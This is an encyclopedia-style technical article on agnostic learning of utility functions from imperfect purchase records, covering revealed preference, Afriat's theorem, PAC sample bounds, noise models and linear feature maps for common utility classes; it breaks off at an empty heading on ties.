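# Agnostic learning of utility functions from imperfect choices

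## Predicting an agent's choices from past choices

Agnostic learning of utility functions is the study of how to predict an agent's choices from its past choices when no simple formula for its preferences fits them exactly. It combines two older subjects. Economists have studied revealed preference, the attempt to infer what people want from what they buy, since the 1930s. Learning theory, which computer scientists have worked on since the 1980s, is the study of how many examples a learner needs before its predictions become reliable.

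The agent in most of this work is a shopper, but it can be anything that picks from a set of options under a constraint. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses the same theory to work out what an adversary's radar is optimising. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the theory to check the consistency of language models, which can answer thousands of made-up budget problems.

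### The buyer's problem

Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, set the problem up as follows. A market offers d goods, one unit of each, and the buyer may take any fraction of a unit. A bundle is a list x of the amounts taken, so each xⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The buyer faces a list of prices p and has a budget B. It also has a utility function U, a rule that gives each bundle a number, higher for what the buyer prefers. It then solves

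maximise U(x) subject to p·x ≤ B,

where p·x is the total cost of the bundle. If several bundles tie for the highest utility, the buyer takes the cheapest, and a fixed rule settles any tie that remains. The learner sees the prices, the budget and the purchase. It never sees U.

Every utility function U has a demand function Û, which maps prices and a budget to the bundle an agent with utility U would buy. Different utility functions can share a demand function, because any transformation of U that preserves its ranking of bundles, such as doubling it, leaves every purchase unchanged. Krishnamurthy therefore recovers a set of candidate utilities and regards a single best estimate as useless. This ambiguity does not affect prediction, which needs only the demand function.

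A learner must start with a utility class, the set of utility functions it will consider. Balcan and colleagues study four classes that economists use widely. In each, a list of non-negative weights a, or something similar, describes the buyer.

- **Linear:** U(x) = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ. Each good adds utility at a constant rate, whatever else is in the bundle.
- **Separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC):** U(x) = Σⱼ Uⱼ(xⱼ), where each Uⱼ is a chain of straight segments whose slopes fall as the amount grows. The first half-unit of coffee might add utility at a rate of 4 and the second half at a rate of 1.
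- **Constant elasticity of substitution (CES):** U(x) = (Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ at most 1. At ρ = 1 this is the linear class. For ρ above 0 one good can stand in for another. Below 0 the goods complement each other, and a bundle that lacks any good with a positive weight has utility zero.
- **Leontief:** U(x) = minⱼ xⱼ/aⱼ. The goods are like ingredients in a recipe, and the scarcest one fixes the utility. CES functions approach this case as ρ falls towards minus infinity.

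The linear class has an especially simple demand function. The buyer ranks goods by utility per unit of money, aⱼ/pⱼ, and buys down the ranking until the budget runs out. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prices are 5, 2 and 4, and the budget is 4. The ratios are then 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so the buyer takes all of the second good for 2, spends the remaining 2 on four tenths of the first, and buys none of the third. An SPLC buyer does the same with segments in place of goods. A Leontief buyer always buys goods in the fixed proportions a, so prices and budget affect only the total amount.

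### What a record of purchases can show

Economists traditionally asked whether any utility function could have produced a given record of choices, which is a weaker question than how to predict future ones. The answer depends on whether the preferences revealed by the choices form a cycle. Suppose that on Monday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys two apples and one pear for 5. One apple and two pears would have cost only 4, so the shopper evidently prefers Monday's bundle. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears, again for 5. Monday's bundle would now have cost only 4, so the shopper seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that rises with the amounts could have produced both choices, because it would have to rank each bundle strictly above the other.

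The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to chains of any length. Here xᵗ is the bundle bought on occasion t and pᵗ is the list of prices then, with superscripts numbering the occasions. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines xᵗ as revealed preferred to a bundle y if y cost no more than xᵗ at prices pᵗ, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. A record satisfies GARP if it contains no chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

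Any buyer who maximises an increasing utility function obviously satisfies GARP. The surprise in Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, is the converse. If a finite record satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase in it. (Concave means, roughly, that further amounts add utility at a rate that never rises.) The proof builds the function. It first finds numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one pair per purchase, such that

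uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for all purchases s and t,

which is a routine linear programming problem. GARP guarantees that a solution exists. The utility function is then

U(x) = minₜ [uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)].

Each purchase defines a sloping plane with height uᵗ at the bundle bought, xᵗ, and the utility of any bundle is the height of the lowest plane there. The inequalities ensure that no other plane is below uᵗ at xᵗ, so U(xᵗ) = uᵗ. Any bundle the buyer could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than xᵗ did, so plane t is no higher than uᵗ there, and the bundle cannot have higher utility than xᵗ.

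This construction fully answers the traditional question but is a poor basis for forecasting. The constructed function has one plane for every purchase, so it grows as fast as the record it is meant to summarise. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) note in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, first presented in 2012, that such functions tend to overfit for this reason.

 (Correction: the year of first presentation is 2012.) Many other functions fit the same record equally well and disagree about the next purchase.

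A short record is also weak evidence about the buyer. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, give the example of a shopper whose ten grocery trips contain no GARP violation, perhaps only because ten trips are too few to expose one. Lahaie (2016), in *Kernel Methods for Revealed Preference Analysis*, shows that when prices are not proportional to quantity, as with bulk discounts, Afriat's construction can misjudge an unseen bundle by an arbitrary amount, because the prices determine its shape.

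### A standard for prediction

To say what good prediction would be, researchers use the probably approximately correct (PAC) model. It goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who studied yes-or-no concepts and let nature pick the examples from an arbitrary probability distribution. Applied to purchases, the model has these parts:

- An unknown distribution P generates situations, each a price list with a budget. Past and future situations are independent draws from the same P.
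- In each situation the agent buys Û(p, B), for some U in the learner's utility class. This is the realizable case, in which some function in the class predicts every choice correctly.
- The learner sees m situations with their purchases and outputs a prediction rule h. Its error is the probability that h(p, B) ≠ Û(p, B) in a new situation. This is 0-1 error: a near miss counts as fully wrong.

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε. The failure probability δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, such as one in which prices hardly moved, and the tolerance ε allows for rare situations that even a good sample misses. In general, ε bounds the excess error over the best function in the class, but here the best function has error zero. The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the smallest number of observed choices that suffices for every P and every U in the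 class.

Independence is a strong assumption for real shopping, where prices trend and a full larder changes what a household buys. What it buys in return is a short proof for any finite class, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set out. A function with error above ε agrees with m independent purchases with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class has N functions, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N·e^(−εm). This is below δ once

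m ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε.

If each weight is a whole percentage, there are at most 101¹⁰ linear utility functions over ten goods. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, about 5,100 purchases are enough.

### Why the class has to be narrow

Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra applied this standard to revealed preference in 2006, and their central result was negative. Lahaie reports that if the learner assumes only that utility is monotone (more of a good never hurts) and concave, the sample complexity is infinite. This means that no finite number of purchases gives a useful guarantee that holds for every distribution, even with unlimited computing time.

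The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of situations in which functions from the class can produce every pattern of high and low demand by a clear margin. This dimension is infinite for the class, so however many purchases the learner has seen, there are distributions under which most situations are still new and the old ones do not constrain them. Zadimoghaddam and Roth connect this to Afriat's theorem. Monotone concave functions can explain any record of purchases that utility maximisation can explain, so assuming that the utility function is monotone and concave does not rule out any of those records.

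Some restriction is needed, and smoothness is one candidate. Gauthier and colleagues extend another result of Beigman and Vohra to demand that changes by at most L times any change in prices and income. They measure error as the average distance between predicted and actual bundles. Such demand is learnable, but their bound contains the factor (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) for ℓ goods, which is 10¹¹ with ten goods and L/ε equal to 10. Smoothness also excludes linear utilities, whose demand jumps when a price ratio crosses a threshold.

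Zadimoghaddam and Roth restricted the formula instead, and began with linear utilities. Their algorithm uses the fact that if the buyer takes a larger fraction of good i than of good j, then the ratio of their weights, aᵢ/aⱼ, is at least the ratio of their prices, pᵢ/pⱼ. Suppose a buyer takes a larger fraction of the apples than of the pears when the prices are equal, and a larger fraction of the pears when apples cost three times as much. The weight on apples is then between one and three times the weight on pears. The algorithm keeps such an interval for every pair of goods, and predicts choices using any weights whose ratios fall within all the intervals.

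A prediction can fail only when a new price ratio falls inside one of the remaining intervals. With d goods there are about d² pairs, so the proof allows each pair an error of ε/d², and the learner needs about d²/ε purchases to make every pair's error that small. If ε is also the allowed probability of failure, the full bound is of order d² ln(d²/ε)/ε. For ten goods and ε = 0.01, this is about 92,000, ignoring constants. The much smaller figure for whole-percentage weights suggests that the d² factor is an artefact of treating pairs separately, and Balcan and colleagues later reduced the bound to about d/ε.

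### The assumption of an exact fit

All these positive results require the agent's true demand function to satisfy the learner's assumptions without exception. If the buyer above once takes more apples on impulse when they cost four times as much as pears, the interval algorithm's lower bound on the weight ratio becomes 4 while its upper bound is still 3. No weights satisfy both bounds, so the algorithm cannot make a prediction. The proof for finite classes also fails, because a single lapse can eliminate every function in the class.

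Real buyers do not always choose consistently. Aguiar and Kashaev (*GARP-EFM*, 2026) examined a portfolio-choice experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods at varying prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. For each of the other 134, no increasing utility function, linear or otherwise, fits the whole record. Many of their choices may still be predictable, and the agnostic model is designed for such agents. It does not assume an exact fit, and the goal is an error close to that of the best function in the class.

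## What the agnostic guarantee promises

A buyer who departs from every utility function in the class will sometimes surprise all of them, so a learner cannot aim for an error near zero. The agnostic model instead requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule h satisfies

err(h) ≤ η + ε.

Here err(h) is the probability that h predicts the wrong bundle in a new situation. The best-in-class error η is the lowest such probability that any demand function in the class achieves, and it depends on the agent, the class and the situations that arise. More data can reduce the excess error ε but not η. As before, δ is the failure probability. When η is zero, the requirement is the same as in the realizable case.

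*On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) gives the full definition. A single distribution D generates each situation together with its purchase, so the same prices and budget may lead to different purchases. A class is agnostically learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D, the algorithm meets the requirement above whenever it receives at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from D.

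The order of these clauses matters because the algorithm and the sample size m are chosen before D, so they have to work for every agent, including one whose lapses fall in the most misleading places. If D came first, the requirement would be trivial to meet, since for any particular D some algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the best function for that D. The order also means that m cannot depend on η, which is a property of D.

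In the requirement, δ refers to the record the learner happened to get, while η + ε refers to future choices. Suppose δ is 0.05 and η + ε is 0.15. If many learners each collected a fresh record of the same shopper, at least 95% of them would learn a rule that is wrong in at most 15% of new situations.

### Where the model comes from

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie chose the word "agnostic" for *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994) because its root means "not known". They pointed out that machine learning practitioners rarely assumed that the limited class of functions they searched contained the truth. Practitioners looked for the best approximation in that class and accepted that even the best might make many errors.

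David Haussler developed much of the framework in 1992, when he generalised the PAC model using ideas from statistical decision theory. He let examples come from any joint distribution over inputs and outcomes, and required the learner's expected loss to be close to the lowest achievable with a given set of decision rules. Haussler studied how much data this takes, while Kearns and colleagues studied how much computation it takes and got mostly discouraging results.

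They also introduced a "touchstone" class, the set of rules the learner is compared with, which may be smaller than the set of rules it can output. If the touchstone class is the linear utility functions, for example, the learner can predict purchases with a more complicated rule, provided that it does nearly as well as the best linear utility function. They still assumed that examples are independent, so the framework is agnostic only about how the agent behaves.

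Balcan and colleagues applied the agnostic model to revealed preference in two paragraphs near the end of their main statistical results. They did so because an agent may "sometimes behave irrationally". They replaced the bound ε with η + ε and stated that the linear, SPLC and CES classes they had analysed remain learnable, because their proofs use compression schemes, which also work in the agnostic case.

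David and colleagues proved that, for 0-1 error, every class that is learnable in the realizable case is also agnostically learnable, however many answers are possible. Shopping requires this generality because the possible bundles form a continuum. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) count even the yes-or-no version of this equivalence among the most surprising results in learning theory.

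### The shopper and the display

Suppose a shopper follows a linear utility function U in 90% of situations and buys whatever is on display in the other 10%. The learner considers all linear utility functions. The demand function Û is wrong only when there is a display, so its error is at most 0.10. Since η is the lowest error in the class, it is also at most 0.10. With ε = 0.05, the learner therefore outputs a rule with error at most 0.15, unless the record is misleading, which happens with probability at most δ.

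The true η may be well below 0.10, because the display sometimes holds what the shopper would have bought anyway. If that happens with one display in four, the error of Û is 0.075.

Another linear function may also predict better than U. Suppose that the only goods are coffee and tea, that U gives them equal weight, and that the budget never covers a whole unit of either. The shopper then normally spends everything on whichever is cheaper. Suppose also that the shop displays coffee exactly when it costs up to 20% more than tea, which happens in 10% of situations, and that the shopper always buys coffee when it is displayed. A utility function that gives coffee 1.2 times the weight of tea predicts every purchase, so η is zero, although U is wrong 10% of the time.

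The learner does not need to know η. In a record of 2,000 purchases, a function with a true error of 0.10 will make about 200 mistakes and one with a true error of 0.15 about 300. The learner only has to compare these counts and pick the function with the fewest mistakes. The required sample size is the same whether the lowest count is 0 or 600. An impulse purchase that would leave the interval algorithm of Zadimoghaddam and Roth with no consistent weights adds one mistake to the count of every function that fails to predict it.

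The bound limits the total error but not where the errors fall, so a rule can satisfy it and still be a poor guide to the shopper's tastes. Suppose η is 0.10, and the learned rule predicts every display purchase but is wrong in 15% of situations, all of them ordinary. This rule meets the bound of 0.15, but it is wrong about one ordinary purchase in six and disagrees with Û in a quarter of all situations.

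### Lapses, narrow classes and changing choices

Displays cause occasional lapses, but η can be large even for an agent who never lapses, if the class is too narrow for the agent's tastes. Consider a shopper with Leontief utility who wants bread and butter in equal amounts. A buyer with linear utility takes all of one good before starting on the other so, ties aside, it ends up with equal amounts only if it can afford everything. If the budget covers everything in 20% of situations, every linear function is wrong in the other 80%. Then η is 0.80, and with ε = 0.05 the guarantee allows an error of 0.85. The learner meets the definition even though its forecasts are nearly useless, because the guarantee assumes nothing about the agent and so puts no limit on η.

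Choices that vary when the situation repeats also raise η. Suppose that, at given prices and with a given budget, a shopper buys coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time. A prediction rule assigns one bundle to each situation, so every rule, from any class, is wrong there at least 30% of the time. Kearns and Schapire studied the yes-or-no version of this problem in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, with cases such as weather forecasting in mind, where the available measurements don't determine the outcome. Similarly, prices and budgets don't determine what a household buys if its purchases also depend on whether guests are coming.

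The lowest error that any rule at all could achieve is

R* = E[1 − max_y P(y | p, B)],

where P(y | p, B) is the probability of purchase y at prices p and budget B, and E averages over situations. A rule achieves R* by naming the most frequent purchase in each situation. The rest of the best-in-class error, η − R*, is due to the narrowness of the class.

Lapses can contribute to either part. If displays appear at random, the same prices lead to different purchases, and the lapses raise R*. If displays depend on prices, as in the coffee example, the purchases follow a fixed pattern, and the lapses raise η only if no function in the class can express that pattern.

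The guarantee applies equally to all these sources, because err(h) counts wrong predictions and D contains no record of their causes. For example, one shopper might always prefer coffee but pick up tea by mistake 30% of the time, while another might prefer tea on 30% of days. If they face the same prices and budgets, they produce the same D, so η and the bound are the same for both. No algorithm that sees only their purchases could tell them apart, even though only the first shopper would want the tea swapped for coffee.

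### Why the prediction must name the right bundle

In the realizable case, Balcan and colleagues defined success more leniently. The bundle predicted from the learned utility function could differ from the one the buyer chose, as long as both had the same value under the buyer's true utility function U. For example, if a buyer values coffee and tea equally and they cost the same, predicting tea counts as a success even when the buyer chooses coffee.

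That definition uses a true U to rate the two bundles. In the agnostic case, the class may not contain such a function, and the agent may not have a utility function at all. Rating the bundles with the learned function would be circular, because we are trying to judge that function's accuracy. The only standard left is what the agent bought, so the agnostic requirement is to predict that exact bundle.

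One drawback is that harmless errors count. If a shopper likes two bundles equally and tosses a coin between them, every rule will be wrong about those choices at least half the time, even though nobody loses anything. Balcan and colleagues exclude ties from their realizable results by assuming that they have probability zero, but an actual shopper may still like two bundles equally and choose at random.

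Another drawback is that serious and trivial errors count the same. In *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) try to avoid this by assuming that a true utility function exists, though it can be any bounded function. They measure how much utility the learned decisions lose compared with those of the best rule in the class.

The paper's example has three equally common kinds of situation and two candidate rules, each wrong about a different kind, so both have an error of 1/3. If one rule misclassifies stop signs and the other misclassifies postboxes, the first is far worse, but a record of correct decisions gives no reason to choose between them. More data of the same type does not help, but asking people to compare total utility across several situations at once does. With k situations in each comparison, the part of the loss that comes from not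 knowing the utilities shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

Bhatia and colleagues also write that revealed-preference methods offer no guarantee when the utility class is wrong. This is too strong, because the agnostic passage in the earlier paper by Balcan and colleagues does offer one, though it covers the number of wrong predictions and not the utility lost.

### Assuming a noise model instead

The main alternative to the agnostic model assumes that the agent has a utility function in the class and that its lapses follow a specified pattern. If these assumptions are true, the learner can use less data and learn more about the agent.

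Random label flips are the simplest pattern of error. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) credits Dana Angluin and Philip Laird with the yes-or-no version, in which each correct answer flips with the same probability, whatever the question. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with k options, in which the true rule picks the option with the highest weighted sum of d features. When the true rule picks option i, the learner sees option j with probability H_ij, which depends only on i and j. The separation σ is the smallest gap between the probability of seeing the right option and that of seeing any particular wrong one.

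As long as σ is not negative, no rule predicts better than the true one, so a search for the best predictor is also a search for the true rule. A positive σ can reduce the number of examples needed from order dk/ε² to order dk/(σε). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is 50 times fewer.

Bounded noise is a weaker assumption. The probability of a lapse may vary between situations, but in every situation the right choice must be more likely than any other by a fixed margin. The true rule is still the best predictor. The saving in data also remains when the probability of a lapse varies, and Diakonikolas and colleagues deduce their bound from an earlier analysis of bounded noise.

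The coffee display breaks both assumptions. The shopper lapses in only 10% of situations overall, but lapses every time coffee is slightly more expensive than tea. A learner using either noise model would wrongly conclude that the shopper values coffee about 20% more than tea. Suppose instead that the coffee display appears at random on one day in five, regardless of prices, and that coffee is more expensive than tea half the time. The shopper still lapses in 10% of situations, but both assumptions hold and the learner correctly recovers the equal weights. A low rate of lapses is therefore not enough to justify a noise model.

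How much harm a false noise model does depends on the method. Picking the function with the fewest mistakes does not use the noise matrix H, so this method still meets the agnostic guarantee with about dk/ε² examples when the noise model is false. The learner's only error is believing that the chosen function is the true one. Other methods invert H during training to undo the noise, so an error in H affects their predictions.

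Boltzmann choice makes a lapse less likely the more utility it would lose. The agent picks an option of utility u with probability proportional to e^(βu), where a larger β means more reliable choices. With β = 1 and two options worth 2 and 0, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time. An observer who knows β and sees this 88 to 12 split can infer the utility gap of 2, whereas a perfect maximiser's choices would show only which option is better.

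This model is common in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from sequences of actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, its behaviour determines how it would rank every possible course of action, but that very slight departures from the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred goals.

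*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) was more encouraging. It found that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error in the assumed behaviour, while the assumption of perfect optimality is robust to none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three standard models, including Boltzmann, is robust to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. The results are compatible because the Boltzmann model is robust only to some errors that have the right structure.

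Short-sightedness is a realistic example of a harmful departure. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who looks at most four steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to see. A learner who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one, or better. Across the simulated environments, using the wrong model harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did when the learner knew its type.

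The agnostic guarantee also does not apply to people who are still discovering their tastes. A viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers is not making independent draws from one distribution D. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about such a person. The first is only that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed choice vanishes over time. Predicting that the latest choice is the best one then works almost as well as the person's own choices do, but no method can reliably recover how much the person values each option. The second is that the person's choices approach a Boltzmann pattern, in which case the frequencies of past choices reveal those values once their total is fixed.

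## Writing utility classes as linear prediction rules

Balcan and colleagues showed that the demand functions of several utility classes share one form, then applied an agnostic guarantee that holds for every class of that form. A rule of this form describes each option by a short list of numbers, called features, takes their sum using fixed weights, and predicts the option with the highest total. Agents differ only in their weights, so the learner only has to find the weights.

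To state this exactly, let s be a situation and let y be an option. A set of prediction rules is a D-dimensional linear class if some feature map Ψ turns each pair (s, y) into D numbers, and every rule h in the set has a list of D weights w such that

h(s) = the option y that maximises w·Ψ(s, y).

Here w·Ψ(s, y) is the weighted sum of the D features. The learner fixes Ψ in advance and uses the same Ψ for the whole class.

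The form comes from structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts answers made of parts. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, give the example of reading a word from an image divided into one piece per letter. A five-letter word has 26⁵ possible readings, nearly 12 million, but far fewer features are needed. The features for each letter of the alphabet can be the sum of the image pieces that the reading assigns to that letter, so 100 measurements per piece give 2,600 features, however long the word is. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the number of examples a good learner needs grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of options.

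A bundle also has parts, which are the amounts of each good. Without this structure, a learner would need separate weights for every option, which is infeasible when the options form a continuum.

### Linear utility

For a buyer with linear utility, the obvious features are the amounts in the bundle. The weights are then the buyer's own weights a, the weighted sum is the utility, and D equals the number of goods, d. A learner could give every affordable bundle these features and every unaffordable bundle a row of zeros, and the right weights would predict the right purchase. But the efficient algorithm for computing the weights from data compares each purchase with the second-best bundle, and a continuum has no second-best bundle, because the bundles between the purchase and any worse affordable bundle are better than the worse one.

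Balcan and colleagues therefore shorten the list of options, using the fact that a linear buyer, who buys goods in decreasing order of aⱼ/pⱼ, buys a fraction of at most one good. To see why, suppose a bundle contains fractions of two goods with different ratios. Moving a little money from the good with the lower ratio to the other would raise the utility at the same cost, so the bundle is not optimal.

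*Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general geometric fact. If one new linear constraint cuts a solid with flat faces, and a linear objective has a unique best point in what remains, that point lies on an edge of the original solid. With three goods, the possible bundles form a cube and the budget is the new constraint. A unique best bundle therefore lies on an edge of the cube, where only one amount varies and the others stay at 0 or 1.

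A bundle is admissible at prices p and budget B if it costs exactly B and contains at most one good in part. If the budget covers everything, the only admissible bundle is a full unit of every good. The feature map is

Ψ((p, B), x) = x if x is admissible, and (0, …, 0) otherwise.

With positive weights, every admissible bundle scores above zero, so it beats every inadmissible one. Prices are not among the features and matter only because they determine which bundles are admissible. There are at most d·2^(d−1) admissible bundles, since any of the d goods can be the partial one and each of the others is either fully included or left out. With 20 goods, this bound is over 10 million, but D is only 20.

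### Three goods worked by hand

Suppose a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the prices are (1, 0.5, 1) and the budget is 1. A whole unit of the first or third good uses up the budget. A whole unit of the second leaves 0.5, which buys half a unit of either of the others. So there are four admissible bundles:

| Admissible bundle | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
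| (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 |

The rule predicts (0.5, 1, 0). Buying goods in decreasing order of utility per unit of money gives the same bundle, because the ratios are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The bundle (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) also costs 1 but is inadmissible. Moving 0.1 of the money from the third good to the second improves it, losing 0.02 of utility and gaining 0.06.

Now suppose the learner sees this purchase without knowing a. The purchased bundle must score higher than the three alternatives, which gives three inequalities. Scoring higher than (1, 0, 0) requires w₂ > 0.5w₁, and scoring higher than (0, 1, 0.5) requires w₁ > w₃. The third inequality follows from these two. Each purchase thus gives a set of linear constraints on the weights, and many different weights can satisfy the constraints from one purchase. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₃ = 0.2, for example, w₂ can be anything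 above 0.25, so a shopper whose weight on the second good varies between 0.26 and 0.35 from day to day will still buy the same bundle at these prices.

### Segments and powers

For an SPLC buyer, the same construction works with one feature per segment. The map splits the amount of each good over its segments, filling them in order. With κ segments per good, this gives κd features, and the weights are the slopes. In the earlier coffee example, with half-unit segments of slopes 4 and 1, the map turns 0.7 units of coffee into the features 0.5 and 0.2, which contribute 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. A bundle is admissible if it costs exactly the budget and at most one segment is partly filled.

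The learner has to know the segment lengths because the feature map depends on them. The weights can change the value of each segment but cannot move its boundary. If the slope changes at 0.6 but the map assumes 0.5, no pair of weights gives the right utility for every amount.

A learner who does not know the lengths can cut each good into ten equal segments, which raises D to 10d. This handles slope changes at multiples of one tenth, but changes elsewhere can cause wrong predictions and so add to the best-in-class error η. Zadimoghaddam and Roth used a similar grid for smooth separable concave utilities and kept bounds on the ratios of slopes at the grid points.

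CES utility needs a longer list of options, because a CES buyer with ρ below 1 spreads money over all the goods. Take two goods with price 1 and weight 0.5 each, ρ = 0.5 and a budget of 1. Half a unit of each gives Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ^ρ a value of about 0.71, while a whole unit of one good gives 0.5. So Balcan and colleagues keep every affordable bundle as an option. For positive ρ, the outer power 1/ρ in the CES formula does not affect the ranking of bundles, and the buyer simply maximises the weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ^ρ. The map is therefore

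Ψ((p, B), x) = (x₁^ρ, …, x_d^ρ) if x is affordable, and (0, …, 0) otherwise,

which again has d features. Balcan and colleagues state a bound on the data needed for this class but do not claim an efficient algorithm.

They give the map only for positive ρ. When ρ is negative, the outer power reverses the ranking, so the features need a minus sign. Zero would then be the highest possible score, and the map has to score unaffordable bundles below at least one affordable bundle.

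The learner must know ρ, as well as the segment lengths, because the features depend on them. A learner who has narrowed ρ down to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 can combine the three lists of features and learn 3d weights. The resulting class contains all three CES classes and mixtures of them.

An agent who fits the CES formula exactly reveals ρ quickly. If the buyer takes less than a full unit of both good j and good k, then

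aⱼ/aₖ = (pⱼ/pₖ)·(xⱼ/xₖ)^(1−ρ).

Suppose a shopper buys equal amounts of coffee and tea when their prices are equal, so their weights are equal. When tea costs twice as much as coffee, the shopper buys four times as much coffee as tea. Then 1 = 2·(1/4)^(1−ρ), so ρ is 0.5. Balcan and colleagues use this relation to recover the whole utility function from two purchases when the learner can set the prices and keep the budget low. When the learner cannot set prices, the shopper may buy a full unit of some goods, and the equation then weakens to an inequality.

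### Leontief utility and the single purchase

Leontief utility is a minimum rather than a weighted sum, and Balcan and colleagues give no feature map for it. They do not need one in the realizable case, because every Leontief purchase is the weight vector a multiplied by some scale β, so one purchase reveals the proportions. For example, if a shopper buys 0.4 units of bread and 0.2 of butter, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The learner can then predict every later purchase, because β is the smaller of B/(p·a) and 1/maxⱼ aⱼ.

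This shortcut fails when the agent can lapse. If a shopper departs from the usual proportions in 10% of situations, a learner that relies on one purchase has a 10% chance of permanently adopting the wrong proportions, so it cannot achieve a failure probability δ of 0.05.

A modified version works. The learner calculates the proportions in each recorded purchase and keeps the ones that mispredict the fewest purchases in the whole record. Out of 100 purchases, about 90 have the usual proportions, which mispredict about 10 purchases. Proportions taken from a lapse are wrong nearly every time. Balcan and colleagues do not mention Leontief utility in their agnostic remarks, but their general theorem on compression schemes covers it, since one purchase is enough to rebuild a rule that fits a whole consistent record. The learner now needs more than one purchase, and the number grows as ε shrinks.

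Small variations in every purchase weaken the guarantee more than occasional lapses do. Suppose the shopper aims for two parts bread to one part butter but is always slightly off, buying 0.41 and 0.20 one day and 0.39 and 0.21 the next. If no proportions ever recur exactly, every Leontief function is wrong about almost every purchase. Then η is close to 1 and the guarantee is empty, even though the shopper's purchases are easy to predict approximately. CES utility has the same weakness, because any change in the weights changes the amounts. Linear utility mostly avoids this problem, as the earlier example of a drifting taste for the second good showed.

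### Other prices, goods and orderings

Many shops give bulk discounts, so the price per unit depends on the amount bought. The same feature map still works, because prices only determine which bundles are affordable. Suppose the shop in the three-good example halves the price of the first good for anyone who buys a whole unit. The shopper can now afford (1, 1, 0), with a utility of 0.8, but the features and weights are unchanged. Balcan and colleagues note that the bound on the amount of data also stays the same, but that the computation may no longer be efficient. If unit prices rise with the amount, for example, the best bundle can contain fractional amounts of several goods, and the short list of admissible bundles excludes such bundles.

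Goods that come only in whole units also fit the form, and the features are then the number of items of each good. At the original prices, a shopper who cannot split goods can afford only one of the three, and chooses the first, which gives utility 0.5. Buying in order of utility per unit of money would have started with the second good and left half the budget, which could not buy anything else. Finding the best set of whole items is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so computing a prediction can be slow when there are many goods, even if the weights are known.

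In *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, Zhang and Conitzer (2020) study a buyer of whole items who has no budget limit and wants at most k goods. The buyer takes the goods with the highest value minus price, leaving out any that cost more than they are worth to the buyer. In simulations with random prices, 500 purchases brought the prediction error below 10% in every setting tested, including one with 100 goods.

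Zhang and Conitzer leave noisy choices to future work, but their model of a buyer can be written as a linear class. With n goods, n features record which goods are in the set, and one more records the set's total price, with a weight of −1. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz extend their bound for linear classes to the agnostic case, so the bound also covers noisy choices by this kind of buyer.

A learner may also want to predict how the agent ranks all the goods by value for money, and not only what the agent buys. The options are then the possible orderings. For each pair of goods, take wᵢ/pᵢ for the good ranked higher and subtract the same ratio for the good ranked lower. The total over all pairs is a weighted sum with d features, and it is largest when the ordering runs from best value to worst. In the three-good example, the ordering 2, 1, 3 scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8, and swapping the first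 two goods reduces this to 0.6. (The formula that Balcan and colleagues print has the opposite sign if π(i) is the rank of good i, and would put the worst value first.)

Ten goods have over 3.6 million orderings, but D is still 10. The 0-1 error is harsh here because swapping two goods at the bottom of the list makes the whole prediction wrong.

### Ties

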